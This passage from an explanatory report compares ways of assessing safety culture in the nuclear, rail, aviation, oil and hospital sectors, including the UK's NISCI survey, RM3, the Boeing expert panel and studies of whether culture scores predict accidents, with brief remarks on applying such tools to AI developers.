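| Accountability | Presence of accountability | 3.40 | 3.65 | 3.32 |
| | Just culture | 3.47 | 3.64 | 3.39 |
| Challenge | Questioning attitude | 4.33 | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| | Sensitivity to weak signals | 4.46 | 4.53 | 4.43 |
| Reporting | Feeling safe | 3.81 | 4.00 | 3.77 |
| | Confidence that concerns lead to action | 3.44 | 3.64 | 3.32 |
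| | Informed compliance | 4.17 | 4.26 | 4.11 |

Workers said they would question something unsafe (challenge, 4.40), but were much less sure that it would make a difference (confidence, 3.44). ONR also compares confidence with feeling safe to report, and suggests that the main barrier to reporting may be a belief that it won't change anything. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the survey did not ask people why they had kept quiet, so a company would have to test it in interviews.

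The average organisation scores higher than the average respondent on every line, which means that organisations with more respondents tended to score lower. A company also needs to know which average it is comparing itself with. A score of 3.50 for confidence, for example, would be above the average for respondents but below the average for organisations, so managers could truthfully report it as either above or below average.

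Organisations' scores varied least for sensitivity to weak signals (standard deviation 0.10) and most for the presence of accountability (0.33). A company that scored 4.40 for weak signals would therefore fall below ONR's trigger, while one that scored 3.40 for accountability would not. The trigger identifies companies that score low relative to their peers, so it cannot show that the whole industry has a problem.

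Siegl and colleagues say that the high scores reflect the high standard of safety in British nuclear power. They may be right, but a complacent workforce could produce the same scores.

ONR also warns companies not to apply these benchmarks to individual teams, because one unhappy person can noticeably lower a small team's average. If nine people in a team of ten score 4 and the tenth scores 1, the average is 3.7. In a department of 200, the same person would barely change the result.

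### Do the scores predict safety?

Siegl and colleagues also had employees rate their organisation's safety performance and their own, to test whether the culture scores were related to safety. Employees' scores for the six dimensions of culture together explained 48% of the variance (how much answers differ from person to person) in their ratings of the organisation and 17% in their ratings of themselves.

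However, the same people rated both the culture and the performance. An employee who has just missed a promotion may rate her employer poorly on everything, while a contented colleague rates it highly. Culture ratings will then correlate with performance ratings, even if neither employee knows how safe the site is.

The researchers take the lower figure for individuals as a sign that the inventory measures the organisation rather than the respondent. But grudges and loyalty would produce the same pattern, because they affect what people think of their employer more than what they think of themselves.

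Ratings by ONR's inspectors provided a better test, because the inspectors had not filled in the staff survey. Sixty-seven inspectors gave 186 ratings of the 15 organisations, or about 12 per organisation, using 11 statements about matters such as maintenance, emergencies and learning from events. Staff at organisations with above-average ratings gave significantly better scores on all six dimensions than staff at those with below-average ratings.

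When the researchers divided the organisations into three groups instead, the top group scored higher than the middle one only on senior leadership, accountability and reporting. Challenge, which had the highest scores across the industry, didn't distinguish the two groups. If nearly everyone reports a questioning attitude, the answers do little to show which company is better.

This is the best evidence for the NISCI, but it covers only fifteen organisations, and the published report describes the differences as significant without giving their size. Some of the inspectors' statements were also about culture, including whether the organisation was open with ONR and whether its decisions put safety first. A company with frank, well-organised managers could impress both its staff and its inspectors while a serious fault went unnoticed.

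The team left out incident records, so the validation shows that the scores agree with informed opinion but does not show that they predict accidents. Researchers have investigated accident prediction separately, using accident and plant-performance records. ONR did not make this distinction in *New safety culture measurement tool developed for Britain's nuclear industry* (2025), which announced that the tool "can predict safety performance". Its current page for users, *Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, is more precise because it specifies performance as rated by workers and inspectors.

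Researchers would need to test the questionnaire again before relying on it at AI developers. Shaw warns that it may otherwise give inaccurate results in other high-hazard industries. The inspector comparison would be especially hard to repeat, because few outsiders know several frontier AI developers well enough to rate them.

### How companies use the survey

The software version has been available for free since June 2025. A company sends a link to its employees and contractors, who need at most 20 minutes to complete the full 60-statement survey. There are also versions with 30 and 15 statements, but ONR requires the full version the first time. Companies may add five statements and five open questions of their own, but they may not change the original 60. This keeps results comparable between companies by preventing managers from rewording statements that score badly.

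Responses are anonymous, and companies cannot download the raw data, so that they can't work out who said what. The small ONR team that runs the system can see each company's results, but ONR's policy is not to pass them to its inspectors in a form that identifies the company. Inspectors lose some useful information, but companies have less reason to coach their staff, and workers have less reason to fear that an honest answer will bring trouble from the regulator.

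Within a year of its launch, over half of Britain's licensed nuclear sites and several suppliers had adopted the NISCI, according to ONR's *Improving nuclear safety culture with the Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory* (2026). Its use is voluntary, but government-level pressure is growing. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce has recommended that company boards assess and actively manage safety culture, and named the NISCI as a way to do so.

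### The full assessment

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) rarely considers a survey sufficient on its own. Its 2025 guide for inspectors recommends collecting survey data first, to find out where the culture looks strong or weak, and then using other methods to explain the results. Companies can skip the second step when they repeat a survey to track progress after an earlier full assessment.

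Suppose a site's survey score is 3.2 for confidence that concerns lead to action, and its maintenance staff give the lowest scores. An assessor meets groups of technicians, who tell her that they no longer report faulty valves because they never hear back. She then checks the maintenance log, because the survey score could be the same whether or not managers acted on the reports. If managers repaired most of the valves within a month but told nobody, they need to start replying to reports. If the reports sat unopened for a year, the site may need more maintenance staff or different managers.

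ONR gives advice on each method:

- **Survey.** Companies normally send it to the whole workforce, and ONR considers a response rate above 30% adequate. That is a low bar, because a company could meet it while two-thirds of its staff stayed silent.
- **Interviews.** Assessors should not rely on volunteers, because people who don't come forward often hold views of high value to the assessment. They should instead invite the people they expect to learn most from.
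- **Focus groups.** Groups usually have 6 to 12 members. People of the same grade may speak more honestly together than they would in front of their managers.
- **Documents.** Reading policies, minutes and incident reports early helps an assessor decide what to ask about.
- **Observation.** An assessor can watch a shift handover or a board meeting, either with a list of things to look for or with an open mind. The open approach takes longer but can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to put on the list.

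Assessors should hold interviews or focus groups until further ones add no new insights. ONR estimates that an experienced assessor may need about 16 interviews or eight focus groups to reach that point, and more if the company has several sites.

The assessor then reads through the notes and labels passages by topic. For example, several workers might mention seeing senior managers around the plant, and she would group these remarks under leadership. Themes that appear in several dimensions are especially useful because they may reveal underlying assumptions that a questionnaire can't detect. If people explain weak reporting, reluctance to speak up in meetings and slow repairs all by saying they don't want to upset head office, she has probably found such an assumption.

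ONR also tells inspectors to check what a company means by "safety" in its assessment. An organisation can be good at preventing falls and cuts but poor at preventing a nuclear accident. Answers to the NISCI can blur the two, since most of its published sample statements refer simply to "safety". A worker who agrees that her manager takes safety seriously may be thinking of falls and cuts. Interviewers can find out which kind of safety she means by asking for examples.

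### Who must commission assessments

In the United Kingdom, the requirement to assess safety culture comes from the IAEA's safety standards rather than from British law, which does not mention safety culture. The country applies these standards to meet its obligations under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. Requirement 14 of GSR Part 2, the standard on leadership and management, obliges senior managers to commission regular assessments of safety culture and of leadership for safety in their own organisation. Self-assessments must cover every level and function. Managers must also arrange an independent assessment, share the results with staff at all levels and act on them.

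Placing the duty on senior managers makes sense because they control the money and authority needed to fix the problems an assessment finds. It also creates a conflict of interest, since the assessment covers their own conduct. Independent assessments reduce this conflict. ONR also wants independent assessments because people inside a culture share its assumptions and find them hard to see.

ONR therefore wants independent assessors to be "culturally distinct" from the company. They may come from a university, a consultancy, the IAEA or another nuclear company. A company's internal inspectors can do the work if outsiders join the team. The company still writes the specification and reviews the report, so its management could try to soften the findings. ONR tells its own inspectors to check that the company has not unduly influenced the findings.

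ONR expects a full self-assessment at least every five years, an independent one at least every ten, and a short survey or similar check every year. These intervals might suit a power station that runs for decades with a stable workforce, but a young company could replace most of its staff and leaders between two independent assessments.

Companies may choose another survey, but they have to show that its developers tested it properly. ONR accepts the IAEA's ten-trait model as a framework for an assessment, but it has doubts about surveys that copy the model's structure, citing de Castro et al. (2013), which tested an earlier IAEA model, and Martínez-Córcoles et al. (2023). If a survey groups unrelated attributes under one trait, such as "decision-making", the trait's score could average answers that have little to do with each other. A company might then spend a year trying to improve the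 score without knowing what it measures.

ONR paid for the NISCI, which competes with the IAEA model, so it is not a neutral judge. However, its criticism of the IAEA model is based on other people's research, and it publishes enough about the NISCI for outsiders to criticise that too.

### ONR's assessment of itself

Regulators need assessments too. The official investigation into Fukushima concluded that Japan's nuclear regulators had put their own organizations' interests ahead of public safety. ONR assessed its own culture in 2019 and then, after an IAEA review mission, commissioned the independent assessment by Clarke and colleagues.

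The researchers used the same mixture of methods in a different order. They started with documents and focus groups, which informed the survey, and then did interviews and observation. In the focus groups, participants wrote each answer on a paper leaf before sharing it and placing it on a board, which probably made it harder for the first confident speaker to influence everyone else. Half of ONR's staff answered the survey. The researchers also interviewed seven people from outside ONR, including representatives of nuclear companies and campaign groups.

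Staff agreed least with the survey statements about psychological safety, such as feeling free to raise concerns and report errors. In focus groups and interviews, they described a fear of making mistakes, which could explain the low scores. One said that "because of the reputational aspect we are not allowed to fail". With only the survey results, ONR might have added another reporting channel, which would have done little for staff who were afraid to admit an error.

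Some of the outsiders said inspectors had treated women unfairly, a complaint that ONR could have missed if the researchers had spoken only to its employees.

ONR hired Clarke and her two co-authors both to examine its own culture and to help develop the NISCI, the survey it now recommends. This could have made them reluctant to criticise ONR, but their report was critical and ONR published it.

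## How do aviation, rail, oil and health care assess it?

The nuclear survey depends on what staff notice and are willing to report. Some other high-hazard industries rely more on judgement by outsiders or on written descriptions of good and bad practice. Oil and gas companies compare themselves with descriptions of cultures ranked from worst to best, British rail inspectors grade how companies manage risk, and the US Congress ordered a panel of experts to examine Boeing. American hospitals also survey their staff, but they pool the results so that each can compare itself with others.

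### The maturity ladder

The ladder grew out of work by Ron Westrum, an American sociologist who sorted organisations by how they treat bad news. In a pathological organisation, managers punish people who bring bad news. In a bureaucratic one they ignore them, and in a generative one they train people to bring it. Dianne Parker, Patrick Hudson and colleagues later added a reactive and a proactive stage, renamed the bureaucratic one "calculative", and used interviews with oil and gas executives to describe each stage.

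The National Academies' *Emerging Hazards in Commercial Aviation* (2024) adapts the stages to airlines and aircraft makers, and keeps Westrum's word "bureaucratic" for the third stage. The signs in this table come from its descriptions, and the last column gives an invented example.

| Stage | What an assessor would see | What happens when a technician reports a sticking valve |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological | No real commitment to safety | His supervisor tells him to get back to work |
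| Reactive | Managers blame individuals for failures, and change procedures after an incident without following up | Nothing, until the valve leaks and a manager disciplines whoever serviced it last |
| Calculative | A safety officer collects statistics and writes standard procedures, but rarely checks whether people understand them; staff who report incidents hear little back | The report gets a number and appears in the monthly figures, and the valve still sticks |
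| Proactive | Managers and workers often discuss near misses; workers help rewrite procedures; the safety director advises top management | An engineer fixes the valve, tells the technician and checks similar valves |
| Generative | Safety is part of every decision, and people at all levels keep looking for what might go wrong | The company also asks why its own inspections missed the fault |

Companies typically use the ladder in group discussions. Staff read descriptions of the five stages for a topic such as incident reporting and choose the one that best fits their workplace. If managers choose "proactive" and technicians choose "reactive", they can discuss why their answers differ.

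The calculative stage is the easiest to misjudge. A calculative company has plenty of procedures, charts and training records, so an assessor who only reads documents could place it one stage too high. To place it correctly, she would also have to ask the technician what happened to his valve.

The National Academies consider the ladder a useful way to think about culture, but not a predictive model. It ignores the subcultures that Schein described, and implies that organisations move upwards, when they can also slip back after a change of leaders. The generative stage may be something organisations aspire to more often than they reach it.

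The committee also would not expect a new aviation company to start at the proactive stage. It suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, could require a newcomer to have sound safety policies and share data before testing its technology, and let it expand as its safety record justifies. A regulator has to be fairly mature itself to do this well, and one stuck at the bureaucratic stage may struggle to help companies past it.

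### How British rail inspectors assign levels

The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), the safety regulator for Britain's railways, uses its own five-level scale, set out in *The Risk Management Maturity Model* (2019) and known as RM3. The levels are adapted from an American scale for software development. Inspectors apply them to 26 criteria, including board governance, staff competence and incident investigation. The criteria draw on inquiries into disasters such as the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

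The table gives the general meaning of each level and the evidence for the first criterion, leadership. "Non-technical skills" are abilities such as communication and decision-making.

| Level | General meaning | Evidence on leadership |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Excellence | The company continually improves | Leaders at all levels share values and look inside and outside the company for better ways to control risk. They persuade rather than coerce, share power with employees and encourage them to work together. Development of non-technical skills is world-class. |
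| 4. Predictable | Managers control variation and can predict results | Leaders act consistently with the safety policy, are credible and open to ideas, and inspire others. They take responsibility for whether the safety management system works. The company develops non-technical skills. |
| 3. Standardised | Good practice has become standard process | Leaders command and control, with some feedback. People follow the rule book, with little flexibility, and collaborate where it tells them to. Staff receive training in specified non-technical skills. |
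| 2. Managed | Each group works repeatably, but groups do similar tasks differently | Some managers lead well on safety, but the company doesn't develop or use their skills consistently. Not all leaders understand its priorities. Collaboration depends on chance and on individuals. |
| 1. Ad hoc | Work is uncoordinated | Nobody shows positive safety leadership, and staff development ignores it. Leaders don't collaborate inside or outside the company. |

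Inspectors interview people at several levels of a company, read documents, watch work on site, and use incidents, complaints and audits. They may pick one risk, such as a train hitting a track worker, and follow its controls from the depot up to the board or from the board down. ORR tells them to consider whether their evidence is consistent, plentiful, reliable and recent. For example, if they find chaotic paperwork at one small depot, they should not assume the same of thirty larger ones.

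Inspectors give each criterion the level that the evidence fits most often. If an inspector has 12 pieces of evidence on leadership, and seven fit level 3, four fit level 2 and one fits level 1, she assigns level 3. This summarizes the company reasonably well, but it hides the worst case, which may be where the next accident happens.

ORR's *Annual report of health and safety on Britain's railways 2024 to 2025* reduces this problem by publishing the lowest and highest levels alongside the main one. For Network Rail, which runs most of the country's track, ORR assessed 21 criteria and rated 13 at level 3 and eight at level 2. Leadership got a 3 and board governance a 2. Safe systems of work also got a 3, but its levels ranged from 1 to 3. ORR did not assess worker involvement that year, which is a significant gap for anyone using the results to judge culture.

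RM3 mainly measures management, but 25 of its 26 criteria include a "culture call-out" at each level, which describes a belief or habit typical of companies at that level. For leadership, employees at the lowest level see little effective leadership on safety anywhere. At levels 2 and 3, people think of leadership as solely or largely a job for senior managers. At the top two levels, leaders promote a positive culture and accept a duty to make it easy for people to admit mistakes. The remaining criterion, organisational culture, collects the call-outs from the other 25.

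ORR advises companies never to combine their results into one overall level, because the value lies in discussing each criterion, but its template for culture does combine them. An invented company, Fenrail, has six criteria at level 4, ten at level 3, seven at level 2 and one at level 1, and so is rated "standardised" for culture overall. A reader who sees only that word would miss what needs fixing. ORR says RM3 is no substitute for a proper culture assessment, and it would be unwise to use the template as one.

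The wording is also loose enough that two inspectors could easily disagree over whether a manager is "credible" or "inspires" people. ORR's *Risk Management Maturity Model (RM3)*, a page for users, lists reducing the "risk of differing interpretation" among its aims. The 2019 edition moved some evidence to different levels, so a company's level could change when its management had not, which makes comparisons over time difficult.

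The inspectors' site visits are probably the most valuable part of the system. In the *Chief Inspector's review* for 2025 to 2026, Hines complains that companies' own checks too often show that arrangements exist on paper, with little evidence that they work in practice. He cites incidents, including a death at Radlett, in which track workers did not get the planned protection.

### The expert panel on Boeing

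Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to convene an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. One reason for concern was that the FAA delegates some of its work to manufacturers. More than 1,000 Boeing employees, still paid by Boeing, inspect aircraft, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

Congress wanted to know whether Boeing's processes fostered a safety culture, whether the company had instilled "a commitment to safety above all other priorities" in the staff who supported this delegated work, and whether it was capable of making the delegated decisions well. The panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, worked from March 2023 to February 2024. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report* describes three sources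 of evidence:

- More than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, including over 100 policies and procedures.
- Seven surveys conducted by Boeing and two of its unions. The panel sorted the answers into positive and negative and looked for nuances in them.
- More than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour. The Boeing interviewees came from six sites and ranged from line workers to a member of the board.

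The panel found a "disconnect" between Boeing's senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Executives described a company-wide "safety journey", but many employees did not know about Boeing's safety culture efforts or their purpose. Staff also doubted that the company would protect them from retaliation if they used its reporting systems.

Boeing preferred employees to report concerns through an online portal called Speak Up, but employees distrusted its promise of anonymity and usually told their managers instead. The panel could not verify that managers recorded and resolved these concerns systematically. In some cases, managers could investigate reports from within their own chain of command, including from employees whose pay they decided. Employees who used the formal systems often never learned the outcome.

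A review of the paperwork alone would have given a better impression of Boeing. In 2020 the FAA accepted the safety management system of Boeing's airliner division as meeting the relevant standards, and the panel agreed that the written procedures reflected them. But the procedures were complex and kept changing, and many employees did not understand their own role in them. Boeing counted how many people completed safety training but did not measure whether they had become more competent. This is typical of a company at the calculative level of the maturity ladder.

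The panel also compared what Boeing said about safety with what it rewarded. Product safety accounted for only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. This is evidence of enacted values that no staff survey would have produced. It doesn't prove that executives cared little about safety, since they could lose their jobs after a serious accident.

The panel's work had limits. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members thought employees treated the interviews as an audit, which may have made the employees more guarded. Confidentiality agreements kept Boeing's internal documents out of the report, so outsiders can't check the panel's reading of them. The report also doesn't quantify the disconnect, so a second panel would find it hard to tell whether it had narrowed.

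A door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, while the panel was still working, but its mandate did not include investigating accidents. The FAA accepted all 53 recommendations that September in a statement titled *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). Nine of them were addressed wholly or partly to the FAA itself.

### The FAA's own safety office

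Congress also requires the FAA to assess the culture of its Office of Aviation Safety every year until 2031 and to survey all the office's staff. The National Academies reviewed the first two assessments.

In 2022 the office used a commercial questionnaire on general organisational culture, with 13 added questions on safety. Only 30% of staff responded. Some staff found it long and could not see how it related to their work. The results suggested that the office was more "passive/defensive" than its senior managers wanted, but what this meant for safety still had to be worked out.

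For the 2023 survey, FAA researchers wrote more than 80 questions, mostly about the nuclear industry's ten safety culture traits, and gave each person a random 20, two per trait. Employees finished in under eight minutes on average, and the response rate rose to 37%. Equivalent surveys at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission get response rates of 70% or more.

Giving each person a random selection of questions lets an organisation ask many questions without tiring anyone, but it produces little information about small teams. If 37% of a 12-person team responds, about four people, only one of them, on average, will get any given question. The FAA also wrote the survey too quickly to test it thoroughly.

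FAA officials said staff felt free to speak up but wanted leaders to be more visible, explain their decisions and share lessons better. The committee thought the survey had improved, but it had seen no evidence that the most senior managers were learning from the results and acting on them. It also considered an annual survey too frequent, since the culture of a large organisation changes slowly. It advised Congress to let the office spend alternate years on focus groups and on telling employees what it had changed.

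The FAA has had difficulty assessing airlines' cultures as well. In 2020, government auditors criticised it for giving inspectors no guidance on the subject. The FAA then decided that full assessments with surveys and interviews would take too many people and too much expertise, so it added prompts to its inspection software for inspectors to record worrying behaviour they came across. The committee thought this might be enough to catch surface signs of a weak culture, and suggested that the FAA would learn more by examining how airlines run their safety management systems.

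### The hospital survey and its database

The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a US federal agency, released a survey of patient safety culture for hospitals in 2004 and revised it in 2019. The current version groups 32 statements into ten measures, such as teamwork, staffing, handovers between shifts and response to error. Staff also rate patient safety in their unit and say how many safety events they reported in the past year.

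A hospital's score on each measure is the percentage of favourable answers. This is easy to explain to a ward manager, but it treats neutral and unfavourable answers alike. A unit where 60% of staff are positive and 40% are neutral gets the same score as one where the other 40% are negative.

AHRQ opened a database in 2007 to which hospitals can voluntarily submit their results. Its reports give averages and percentiles, broken down by hospital size, type of unit and staff role, so a hospital can distinguish its own problems from those that most hospitals share. Suppose 50% of a hospital's answers are favourable on response to error and 80% on teamwork, while the average hospital scores 45% and 87%. This hospital is below average on teamwork, even though that is its higher score, and it could ask better-performing hospitals what they do differently.

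The hospital still should not ignore response to error, since half its answers on that measure were not favourable. As with ONR's trigger scores, a comparison with peers can hide a weakness they all share. The averages may also overstate how well hospitals do in general, since those that volunteer their results probably take safety more seriously than those that don't.

### Cost, comparability, depth and manipulation

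These ratings are judgements based on how each method works.

| Method | Cost | Comparability | Depth | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maturity ladder | Low | Poor, because groups read the descriptions differently | Moderate, if managers and workers discuss their answers | Easy, because the company grades itself |
| RM3 | Moderate to high, because it needs trained inspectors | Fair within one edition | Good on management, limited on beliefs | Harder, because inspectors compare documents with work |
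| Expert panel | Very high | Poor, because it produces no scores | High | Hard, although a company can brief its witnesses |
| Hospital survey | Low for each hospital | Good, because everyone answers the same questions | Low | Fairly easy, if managers press staff for good answers |

Interviews take much more time than surveys. The Boeing panel's interviews alone took more than 250 hours of employees' time, enough for about 1,900 people to complete an eight-minute survey. The survey would have given Boeing a score to track from year to year, but it probably would not have revealed that managers could investigate reports from within their own chain of command. The difference in time is another reason to follow ONR's order, with a survey first and then interviews where the scores need explaining.

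People have more reason to distort the results of all four methods when a bad result has consequences. *RM3* (Ablitt, 2019), a presentation by a deputy director at ORR, left open whether the levels should influence enforcement and, if so, how to keep companies using the model openly. British rail companies have a legal duty to keep improving their safety management, so an inspector has some grounds to press a company that stays at level 2. But if a low level could lead to prosecution, managers would have a reason to steer inspectors away from their weakest depot, which is the one inspectors most need to visit.

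## Do safety culture scores predict accidents?

Safety culture scores correlate modestly with injuries and minor failures, but nobody has shown that they predict disasters. Disasters are too rare for researchers to test this statistically, so they compare scores with more frequent events, such as worker injuries and emergency shutdowns.

Most of these studies report a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1. A correlation of −1 would mean that accidents fell in a straight line as scores rose, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in accidents that scores account for. If the correlation is −0.3, scores account for 9% of the variation, and other causes and chance account for the remaining 91%.

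### American nuclear plants

An early review for the NRC concluded that evidence linking culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. In *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) looked for such a link at nuclear plants. They used a survey sent in the summer of 2010 to about 100 randomly chosen people at each site. Just under half replied, giving 2,876 usable responses from 63 sites, or 97% of the operating plants in the United States.

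The researchers averaged the answers to 60 statements at each site. They then compared the averages with 11 performance measures that the NRC and INPO already collected, first for 2010 and then for 2011. A higher figure means worse performance on every measure, so a useful culture score should correlate negatively with all of them. Asterisks mark correlations that were statistically significant at the 5% level.

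| Measure | Correlation in 2010 | Correlation in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety allegations that staff made to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that point to a wider weakness | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Of these, findings about human performance | −0.28* | −0.12 |
| Of these, findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
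| Recurring weaknesses that the plant had not dealt with adequately | −0.23 | −0.26* |
| Level of NRC oversight | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Rate of events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Rate of accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Morrow and colleagues conclude that the links were generally stronger and more consistent when performance and culture were measured in the same year. This is true of several measures, including human error, but the overall culture score's average correlation across all 11 measures was about −0.26 in the same year (2010) and −0.27 the year after. The set of measures that correlated with culture changed more than the average did. Six measures correlated significantly with the score in 2010 and seven in 2011, but only three did in both years.

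Some of this shifting may be real: the researchers suggest that problems build up at a plant before the NRC steps in, which would explain why oversight correlated with culture only in the later year. The rest is probably chance. For example, staff ratings of training correlated at −0.46 with emergency shutdowns in 2010 and only −0.09 a year later.

The 2011 figures are the better test, because staff at a plant that had just had several shutdowns might have rated its culture lower because of them. But even these figures don't show that culture caused anything. A plant with old, unreliable equipment could have unhappy staff in 2010 and breakdowns in both years. To rule this out, Morrow and colleagues would have needed to check whether the culture score improves a forecast that already accounts for the plant's 2010 performance, which they did not do.

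Their results are also relevant to writing survey questions. Statements about the respondent's own responsibility for safety scored an average of 6.54 out of 7, and these scores had little relationship with most performance measures. Nearly everyone claimed to be responsible, at good and bad plants alike, which strengthens the suspicion that the NISCI's high scores for challenge are partly due to people rating themselves generously.

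### Injuries in other industries

Researchers have run many smaller studies of safety climate in factories, hospitals, construction and offshore oil. Pooling such studies in a meta-analysis gives a more reliable estimate than any single study can. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) found a correlation of −0.39 between a group's safety climate and its accidents and injuries, but only −0.14 between an individual's view of the climate and their own accidents. Both figures are corrected for unreliable questionnaires, which makes them stronger than the raw correlations. The group correlation may be stronger because averaging over a group reduces the effect of personal quirks and luck.

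The group figure is also more trustworthy because 64% of the group outcomes came from records or outside observers, whereas 92% of the individual outcomes were self-reported.

Christian and colleagues also looked at safety knowledge, which is close to what this report calls competence. Safety knowledge correlated strongly with safe behaviour (0.61) but only weakly with accidents (−0.11), and the correlation with accidents was not statistically significant. That correlation comes from three studies with 461 people, which is too little evidence to conclude that competence doesn't matter. But an assessor who finds a knowledgeable workforce has little statistical basis for predicting fewer accidents.

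Many studies of safety climate and injuries count injuries that happened before the survey, so they don't test whether scores predict accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) separated these from studies that counted injuries after the survey. Climate had a correlation of −0.24 with later injuries and a slightly stronger one, −0.29, with past injuries. Workers who have seen a colleague get hurt may reasonably think less of their employer's safety practices, so the score from a survey taken just after a serious accident may partly reflect that accident.

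The difference between −0.24 and −0.29 is too small to show which direction is stronger. The first figure comes from 11 sets of results and the second from ten, and their margins of error overlap almost completely. A 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the opposite pattern, with climate more closely related to later injuries than to earlier ones.

Two other results from Beus and colleagues limit how far an assessor can rely on a score. Climate predicted injuries less well over longer periods, perhaps because managers, equipment and the climate itself had time to change. The researchers also estimated that the true correlation between climate and later injuries could lie between −0.65 and 0.18, depending on the workplace and the method, so in some workplaces a better climate might not go with fewer injuries.

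Some of the questionnaires also included questions about how dangerous the job was, which is not part of safety climate. Scores from questionnaires with more of these questions were more strongly linked to past injuries. For example, a roofer knows his work is dangerous and is more likely than an accountant to have fallen, whatever his employer's attitude to safety.

More recent work has done little to change this conclusion. *How is safety climate formed* (He et al., 2019) calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes", but it cites the meta-analyses by Christian and Beus for this, and its own research was about what shapes climate.

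### BP's Texas City refinery

Nearly all of these studies counted injuries to workers, but a site with a low injury rate can still be at serious risk of an explosion. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170.

The US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review. James Baker, a former US Secretary of State, led the 11-member panel. *The Report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel* (2007) found that BP had greatly improved personal safety, which concerns falls, vehicle accidents and other incidents that usually hurt one worker at a time. BP had not given the same emphasis to process safety, the prevention of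 leaks, fires and explosions. It wrongly took its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

A company could easily make this mistake. Falls are common enough for managers to count every month, and handrails and better boots can reduce them, but these measures don't affect whether an alarm sounds when a tower is too full. But BP had other warnings, including two fatal incidents at Texas City in 2004.

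The Panel surveyed workers at all five of BP's US refineries specifically about process safety. It also interviewed staff and managers, held public meetings in the refinery towns and sent in technical experts. It found that each refinery had its own culture. Cherry Point, in Washington State, had a very open and trusting environment, and Carson, in California, had a generally good one. Texas City, Toledo and Whiting lacked such an environment, although Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving.

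However, the Panel found some of the same weaknesses at all five sites, including Cherry Point. People tolerated serious departures from safe operating practice and seemed complacent about major risks. Trust between workers and managers helps reveal problems, but colleagues who trust one another can still get used to a broken alarm. A refinery could therefore score well for openness and still be dangerous.

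The Panel's survey can't show whether culture scores predict accidents, because it took place in 2006, after the explosion. Surveys from just before a disaster are rare, though one covered Transocean's rigs in the weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded in 2010.

Investigators' reports have a similar weakness as evidence. Griffin and Curcuruto, reviewing safety climate research, note that reviews of major accidents consistently identify failings in how managers ran the organisation. But investigators seldom look for the same failings in companies that had no accident. If most companies have these failings, finding them after an accident doesn't show that they caused it.

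### Too few companies and too few accidents

The small number of organisations in most high-hazard industries makes scores hard to validate. Only 15 organisations took part in the comparison of NISCI scores with inspectors' ratings, for example. Suppose a study of 15 organisations found a correlation of 0.5 between their culture scores and their safety records, which psychologists would consider strong. The margin of error takes three steps to calculate:

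1. Convert the correlation to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical, using Fisher's formula z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]. For r = 0.5, z is 0.549.
2. Calculate the standard error, which is 1/√(n − 3). For 15 organisations it is 1/√12, or 0.289.
3. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range from −0.017 to 1.115, and convert both ends back to correlations.

The 95% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.81, so the study would be compatible with anything from no relationship to a very close one. With only nine organisations, the interval would be wider, from −0.25 to 0.87. Even with 63 sites, as in the American nuclear study, a correlation of 0.30 has an interval from about 0.06 to 0.51.

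The problem is worse when accidents are rare. Suppose there are nine frontier AI developers, and each has a 1% chance of a severe accident in any year. The expected number of accidents is 9 × 0.01 = 0.09 a year, or about one every 11 years. If each developer's risk is 3%, the expected number is 0.27 a year, or about one every four years.

One accident would be weak evidence about whether a culture score is accurate. Suppose a score correctly identifies five of the nine companies as safer, each with a 1% chance of an accident per year, and the other four as more dangerous, each with a 3% chance. There is still a 29% chance that the first accident will happen at one of the safer companies, and many people would then dismiss the score as worthless. Each of the more dangerous companies also has a 74% chance of going a decade without an accident, and its executives could cite that record as proof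 of a good culture.

Researchers therefore have little choice but to test scores against smaller, more frequent failures, as Morrow and colleagues did. This only works if the smaller failures have the same causes as disasters. BP's injury rates were a poor choice because the injuries had different causes from the disaster there. A count of overdue alarm inspections would have been better, since a tower can overflow unnoticed if its alarm is broken.

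### Silbey's and Hopkins's objections

Some sociologists object more fundamentally that "culture" is a poor explanation for accidents even when it correlates with them. Susan Silbey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in *Taming Prometheus* (2009) that talk of safety culture tends to shift blame, because it often leads people to focus more on workers' attitudes than on who had the power to set budgets, staffing and deadlines. For example, the Baker Panel found that operators and maintenance staff at BP's refineries sometimes worked a great deal of overtime. A survey might record an exhausted operator as complacent when the real problem was that his managers had not hired enough people.

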